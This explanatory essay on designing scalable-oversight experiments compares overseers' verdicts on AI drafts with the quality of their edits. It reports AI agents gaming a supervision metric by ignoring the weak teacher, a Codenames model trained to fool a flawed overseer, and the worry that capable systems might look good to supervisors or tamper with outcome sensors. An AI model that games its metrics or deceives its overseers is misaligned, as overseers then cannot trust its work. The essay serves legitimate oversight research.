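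A single number is also tempting to optimize. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for training methods that would raise the PGR on a set of preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how the two best methods performed on other tasks. One scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

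Some of the agents' other solutions did not involve supervision. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak teacher. On coding, an agent ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. If they had looked only at the score, they could have credited the weak supervisor for results that did not use its labels. The model-alone baseline guards against the same mistake in experiments with human teams.

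### Training a model to fool its overseer

A model that does well under a flawed overseer may not have found the flaw yet. A project that began in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, addressed this by rewarding the model for looking for the flaw.

The researchers used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses the words closest in meaning to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. During training, the reward came instead from an overseer, a short program with a deliberate flaw. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, and a biased one underestimated how close two of them were to the clue, so both tended to overrate clues.

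In the basic protocol, the overseer estimated the score directly. In another, the model listed the words it was aiming for, a second model named bad words that the program would guess first, and the overseer only had to check these objections. The researchers trained each version with an ordinary reward and again with a bonus for clues that the flawed overseer rated higher than a flawless one would. True scores on new games were:

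| Protocol | Overseer | Ordinary reward | With bonus for fooling the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No flaw | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Basic | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| With critic | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Basic | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| With critic | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

Under ordinary training, the critic made little difference, and with the biased overseer the version with the critic scored slightly lower. With the bonus, the critic made a large difference to robustness. Without a critic, the negligent overseer still rated the clues at 4.00 points when their true value had fallen to 1.73. The critic protected completely against negligence by design, because it took over searching the bad words. It couldn't correct the overseer's bias, but it made the bias much harder to exploit.

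A third overseer skipped two of the good words and so tended to underrate clues. With the bonus, the share of clues it scored correctly rose from 49 to 66 percent, while the true score fell from 3.06 to 2.71. Its verdicts became more accurate because the clues got worse, which made its low scores correct more often. The researchers' main criterion was still whether the overseer could evaluate the trained model accurately, because a bad model is less dangerous if its overseer correctly rates it as bad. That is a sensible priority for safety, but a useless model could meet the criterion, so researchers also need to report the true score.

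The test would be harder to apply to people. These overseers had simple flaws that the researchers wrote themselves, and the bonus required a flawless overseer for comparison. With human reviewers, experts would have to serve as the flawless overseer throughout training, which rules out the strict form of sandwiching. Such an experiment could still be worthwhile as a stress test of a method that has already passed the ordinary test.

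### Work that only looks good

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, commenting on Cotra's proposal, thought the most likely failure was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good", because people can't reliably evaluate outcomes. He expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to be useless at best and harmful at worst. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their outputs are optimised to look good to people. He liked sandwiching because it addresses this failure, but he thought there was an 80 percent chance that nobody could solve it in a way that carries over between domains without major conceptual progress.

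Cotra agreed that the problem was serious but not that plain human feedback would give the most impressive results. She thought machine learning researchers would probably be more impressed by a group that made sandwiching work, and that attempts at sandwiching could produce the conceptual progress. Wentworth replied that making something look impressive is much easier than solving a hard problem, so if nobody solves it, the most impressive results will be those that avoid it. Cotra thought their real disagreement was about whether anyone would solve it. Few people had tried, and nobody knew whether the problem was fairly easy or very hard.

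Later training experiments support Wentworth on the narrower point about measurement. Kenton and colleagues saw approval rise while accuracy fell, and the negligent Codenames overseer kept approving clues that had become much worse. Cotra's reply doesn't contradict this, because it is about whether sandwiching can succeed, not whether approval is a safe measure of success.

His objection applies to both the artifact score and the verdict score, because it concerns who supplies the reference. If the users of a document grade it, or other non-experts decide whether a reviewer's verdict was right, either score can reward work that only looks good. Experts are a better reference, but their final comparison of two trained models is also human feedback, and a model that has learned to mislead non-experts may mislead some experts too. Even the experts in Recchia and colleagues' study often failed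 to identify the actual error in a flawed argument.

Cotra suggested hindsight as a further check. Researchers could compare a stock-picking model trained on analysts' feedback with one trained on which shares rose over the following year. She would not want to rely on outcomes permanently, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that record them.

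## How can one experiment measure both?

Some existing experiments come close to measuring both scores. In their translation study, Sarti and colleagues kept the machine's translation and every edited version, and had other translators grade a sample of each using the same error categories and a score from 0 to 100. To measure both, they would mainly have needed to ask the editors for a verdict on the machine's translation before they changed it.

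In the earlier medical example, a model summarises reports of clinical trials, people without medical training oversee it, and doctors act as the experts.

### From the draft to the grades

The researchers save the model's summary before anyone edits it. The doctors need it to assess the overseer's verdict, and their grade for it is also the model-alone baseline.

Before the software lets her edit the summary, the overseer reads it, calls it sound or flawed, and gives a probability that she is right. She also marks each error she finds and briefly notes what is wrong. Recording all this before she edits makes it clear that her verdict is about the model's version. The marked errors show whether she rejected a summary for the right reason, and the probabilities show whether she knows which of her verdicts are more likely to be right.

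She then edits the text, and the researchers save her version. Rewording a sentence can make her notice an error she missed while reading, so it is worth asking her about the original again at the end. The researchers should keep this answer separate from her first verdict, which shows what she could find by reading alone.

The doctors grade both versions on one rubric, without knowing who wrote or edited them. They should not see the two versions of a summary side by side, because the differences would reveal the edits. *RadMatch* (2026), which presents a method for scoring radiology reports finding by finding, had four radiologists work in roughly this way. They read reports in shuffled order without knowing which errors the researchers had planted, and tied 94.5 percent of the errors they found to a particular line. Expert marks tied to lines can be compared directly with the overseer's.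 In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, the radiologists recorded only three errors, none clinically significant.

The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the same radiologists judged 71 percent of the invented findings insignificant. An overseer who let such a finding through might have been right to do so. In an experiment with planted flaws, the experts should therefore confirm that each one is a flaw before anyone counts it as missed.

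Graders are also inconsistent. If they changed their minds about 5 percent of texts on a second reading, then among 60 summaries that an overseer had left alone, about three would seem to have got better or worse. An unchanged summary should therefore keep its original grade. Giving the graders some identical texts twice would show how much of the apparent change in the summaries the overseer did edit is noise.

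### Four groups and two baselines

The researchers randomly assign overseers to four groups, or arms, which all work from the same trial reports:

- **Verdict only.** They judge the model's summaries and never edit them.
- **Verdict, then editing.** They follow all the steps above.
- **Editing only.** They edit the summaries without giving a verdict first.
- **From scratch.** They write their own summaries and never see the model's.

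Comparing the two editing groups shows whether asking for a verdict changes the finished text. Comparing the verdict-only group with the editing group that also gives verdicts shows whether people judge differently when they know they will have to edit. They might flag more problems because they can fix them, or fewer because each flag adds to their work.

The from-scratch group shows whether the model's draft helped at all. *Confirmation bias* had ten people research the questions online without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73 percent, about the same as the two groups who had the answers. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the group was so small and wasn't part of the random assignment, but without it there would have been no reason to ask whether seeing the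 answers helped.

The model-alone baseline requires no further work, and neither does the rule of answering when one knows and deferring otherwise. Before writing, each person in the from-scratch group states how confident she is that she can write the summary well. The rule uses her summary if her confidence is above a cutoff and the model's draft if it isn't. Nobody using the rule has to read the model's draft, so a team that only matches the rule's results has shown no evidence of oversight. The researchers should choose the cutoff using other summaries, because picking the best one after seeing the results would make the rule look better than it is. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own system, which used a cutoff to divide sentences between people and an AI checker.

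Sarti and colleagues offer a good way to assign people to conditions. They had all the translators edit a few practice documents, grouped the translators as fast, average or slow, and randomly assigned people within each group. Having everyone work in every condition would require fewer people, but those who had just given verdicts might keep forming them silently in the editing-only condition.

### An invented example

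All the numbers here are invented. The model writes 100 summaries, 60 of them sound and 40 with one flaw each. An overseer in the second group flags 30 of the flawed summaries, marking the right passage each time, and also flags 12 sound ones. Her verdicts are right on the 30 flawed summaries she flagged and the 48 sound ones she accepted, so her verdict score is 78 percent.

She then repairs 15 of the 30 flaws and spoils 3 of the 12 sound summaries she had flagged. That leaves 57 of the original sound summaries plus 15 repaired ones, so 72 final summaries are sound, compared with 60 from the model alone.

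Now suppose a better editing tool finds the relevant line of the trial report for any passage she marks, and this lets her repair all 30 of the flaws she catches. The number of sound summaries rises to 87, while her verdict score stays at 78 percent. A paper that reported only the number of sound summaries would seem to describe a large advance in oversight, although she is no better at noticing errors. Reporting only her verdict score would leave out the 15 additional sound summaries.

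The full results might look like this, per 100 summaries:

| | Verdict only | Verdict, then editing | Verdict, then editing with better tool | Editing only | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught | 29 | 30 | 30 | not known | – |
| Flaws missed | 11 | 10 | 10 | not known | – |
| Sound drafts flagged | 13 | 12 | 12 | not known | – |
| Flaws repaired | – | 15 | 30 | 14 | – |
| Flaws introduced | – | 3 | 3 | 4 | – |
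| Verdict score (%) | 76 | 78 | 78 | – | – |
| Final texts sound (%) | – | 72 | 87 | 70 | 45 |
| Minutes per text, checking | 6 | 6 | 6 | not known | – |
| Minutes per text, editing or writing | – | 8 | 5 | 12 in all | 25 |

Of the 28 flawed summaries that remain in the second column, the overseer missed the flaw in 10, caught it but couldn't repair it in 15, and introduced it herself in 3. The better tool lets her repair those 15, and most of the remaining flaws are ones she didn't notice. Since real summaries can have several flaws, a paper should count flaws as well as summaries.

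To apply the rule of answering or deferring, suppose that people in the from-scratch group were confident about 30 of the summaries, and that 27 of those were sound. If 38 of the model's drafts of the other 70 are sound, the rule yields 65 sound summaries. So 5 points of the overseer's 12-point gain over the model alone were available without anyone checking the model's work.

*Looks Fine to Me* traced each of its 71 hidden defects through several stages. Participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in 35 cases, recognised the defect in 30, and fixed 26 of those 30. Two other defects disappeared without going through these stages. Participants had therefore recognised only 4 of the 43 defects that survived, so a better editing tool would have helped with 4 at most. This is nearly the opposite of the invented example. The researchers had to infer from participants' messages,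 tests and edits which defects they had recognised, whereas a verdict before editing would have recorded this directly.

### When the overseer has an AI assistant

Many oversight methods give the overseer an assistant that comments on the model's work. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind, who led the fact-checking experiments with Jain, warns in her talk *Scalable Oversight* that a gain in average accuracy can hide two problems. People may do worse than they would have done alone when the assistant is wrong, a sign that they trust it too much. They may also score below 100 percent when it is right, a sign that they trust it too little.

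To continue the invented example, suppose that an assistant labels each of the 100 drafts sound or flawed, and is right about 80 of them. The overseer's correct verdicts are:

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (80 drafts) | 64 | 74 |
| Assistant wrong (20 drafts) | 14 | 10 |
| All 100 drafts | 78 | 84 |

The average rises by six points, but on the drafts where the assistant is wrong, the overseer's accuracy falls from 70 to 50 percent. The gain depends on the assistant being right most of the time. On harder material where the assistant was right about only half the drafts, the same overseer's accuracy would fall from 75 percent without it to about 71 percent with it. This matters for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where nobody knows how often the assistant is right.

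Jain and colleagues found a pattern like this when they showed raters the AI checker's reasoning and labels, except that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They sorted cases by whether the checker's final label was right, but they note that a checker can reach a wrong label from good evidence, which may still help a rater. An experiment with editing should also sort cases by whether the assistant's suggested correction is right, since an assistant can correctly flag a sentence as wrong and still propose a bad replacement.

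### What can go wrong

Asking for a verdict may change the editing that follows. A related technique, called cognitive forcing, makes people stop and think, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that this reduces people's tendency to accept AI advice automatically, and that in one-off decisions it does so more reliably than explanations. However, three such measures failed in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance.

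This evidence is only indirect, because an overseer who judges a draft has already read what the AI wrote. She might edit more carefully after giving a verdict, or she might call a summary sound and then feel reluctant to change it. Asking her wouldn't settle which happened. Most of Sarti and colleagues' translators said the highlights hadn't influenced their editing, yet the Italian translators who saw highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't. The editing-only group is there to test whether giving a verdict changes how overseers edit.

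Answering this question well takes a lot of data. In the invented table, the two editing groups differ by two points, which could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of five points, an experiment would need about 1,260 edited summaries per group, even if the summaries were all independent. They aren't independent, because each person edits many summaries and several people edit the same one. In *Confirmation bias*, the questions differed in difficulty much more than the participants differed in ability, and in *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task. Researchers should therefore use many different drafts, give every group the same ones, and account for differences among both people and drafts in the analysis.

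Graders may also guess which texts a person has edited, and some graders will be better at this than others. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, describes one experiment in which university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI-written texts and 64 percent of human ones, and another in which mental health clinicians couldn't tell AI advice from experts' advice. But *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users, who probably now include many doctors, are good at recognising AI text, even when somebody has paraphrased it to disguise its origin. The researchers can remove obvious clues such as formatting, and ask graders to guess the source of each text after grading it. If the graders guess well, and the texts they believe to be human get better marks than their listed errors explain, the artifact scores are suspect.

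It is hard to tell from a rewritten text what its editor noticed, and people may well rewrite even when their job is to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which experts had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests, and most of them set out to grade every test themselves and compare the results. As with the translations, the size of an edit doesn't show what the editor noticed. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors who didn't know where an abstract came from changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, but that figure alone can't show whether the AI abstracts had fewer faults.

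Reporting how much of each draft survived still helps. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found that volunteers writing video descriptions kept 93 percent of one AI system's drafts and 67 percent of another's, and that those who contributed more of the text took longer. If an overseer keeps hardly any of a draft, her earlier verdict and marks are the only good evidence of what she found wrong with it.

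Time limits alone can decide the result. If everyone gets 15 minutes, the people who give a verdict first have less time to edit, and those writing from scratch may not finish. If the verdict gets its own extra minutes, that group spends longer with the text. In the first wave of *Confirmation bias*, participants were to start their 20-minute timer before reading the question, so those who also had GPT-4's research suggestions to read had less time for research. That may be why they did slightly worse than the others in that wave but not in the second, when everyone started the timer after reading. Other things changed between the waves too, including a bonus for right answers, so the timer may not be the cause, but a better design would have ruled it out.

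Setting a generous time limit and reporting the actual times is safer. Saving the text every few minutes would also let researchers compare the groups after equal amounts of work. Researchers should report times for each person, because averages can mislead here as well. In the radiology experiment by Acosta and colleagues, the AI drafts cut one reader's average from 717 to 398 seconds per report, while another's rose from 947 to 1,015. The researchers timed each report only from opening to signing, so the data don't show how much of that time went into checking the draft.

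Participants' performance can change during an experiment as they gain practice or become suspicious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants learned after the first three tasks which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. One said that the results had made them suspect a trap. Overseers rarely get such a warning in ordinary work, so researchers who want to measure normal performance should withhold the results until the end. Practice can also affect comparisons between rounds. Jain and colleagues got their best overall result in a round open to people who had taken part before, but they compared it with unaided ratings from the first round. They acknowledge that practice may partly explain the high accuracy. Researchers can avoid this problem by running a new unaided group alongside each assisted one.

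Researchers who can't run all four groups should keep the one that gives a verdict and then edits, because only that group provides both scores for the same drafts. The editing-only group is the next most useful, because without it a critic can object that asking for a verdict produced the result. Expert grading will probably cost the most. Grading only the finished texts, as Acosta and colleagues did, would save money, but the researchers would then have no draft grades to score the verdicts against.
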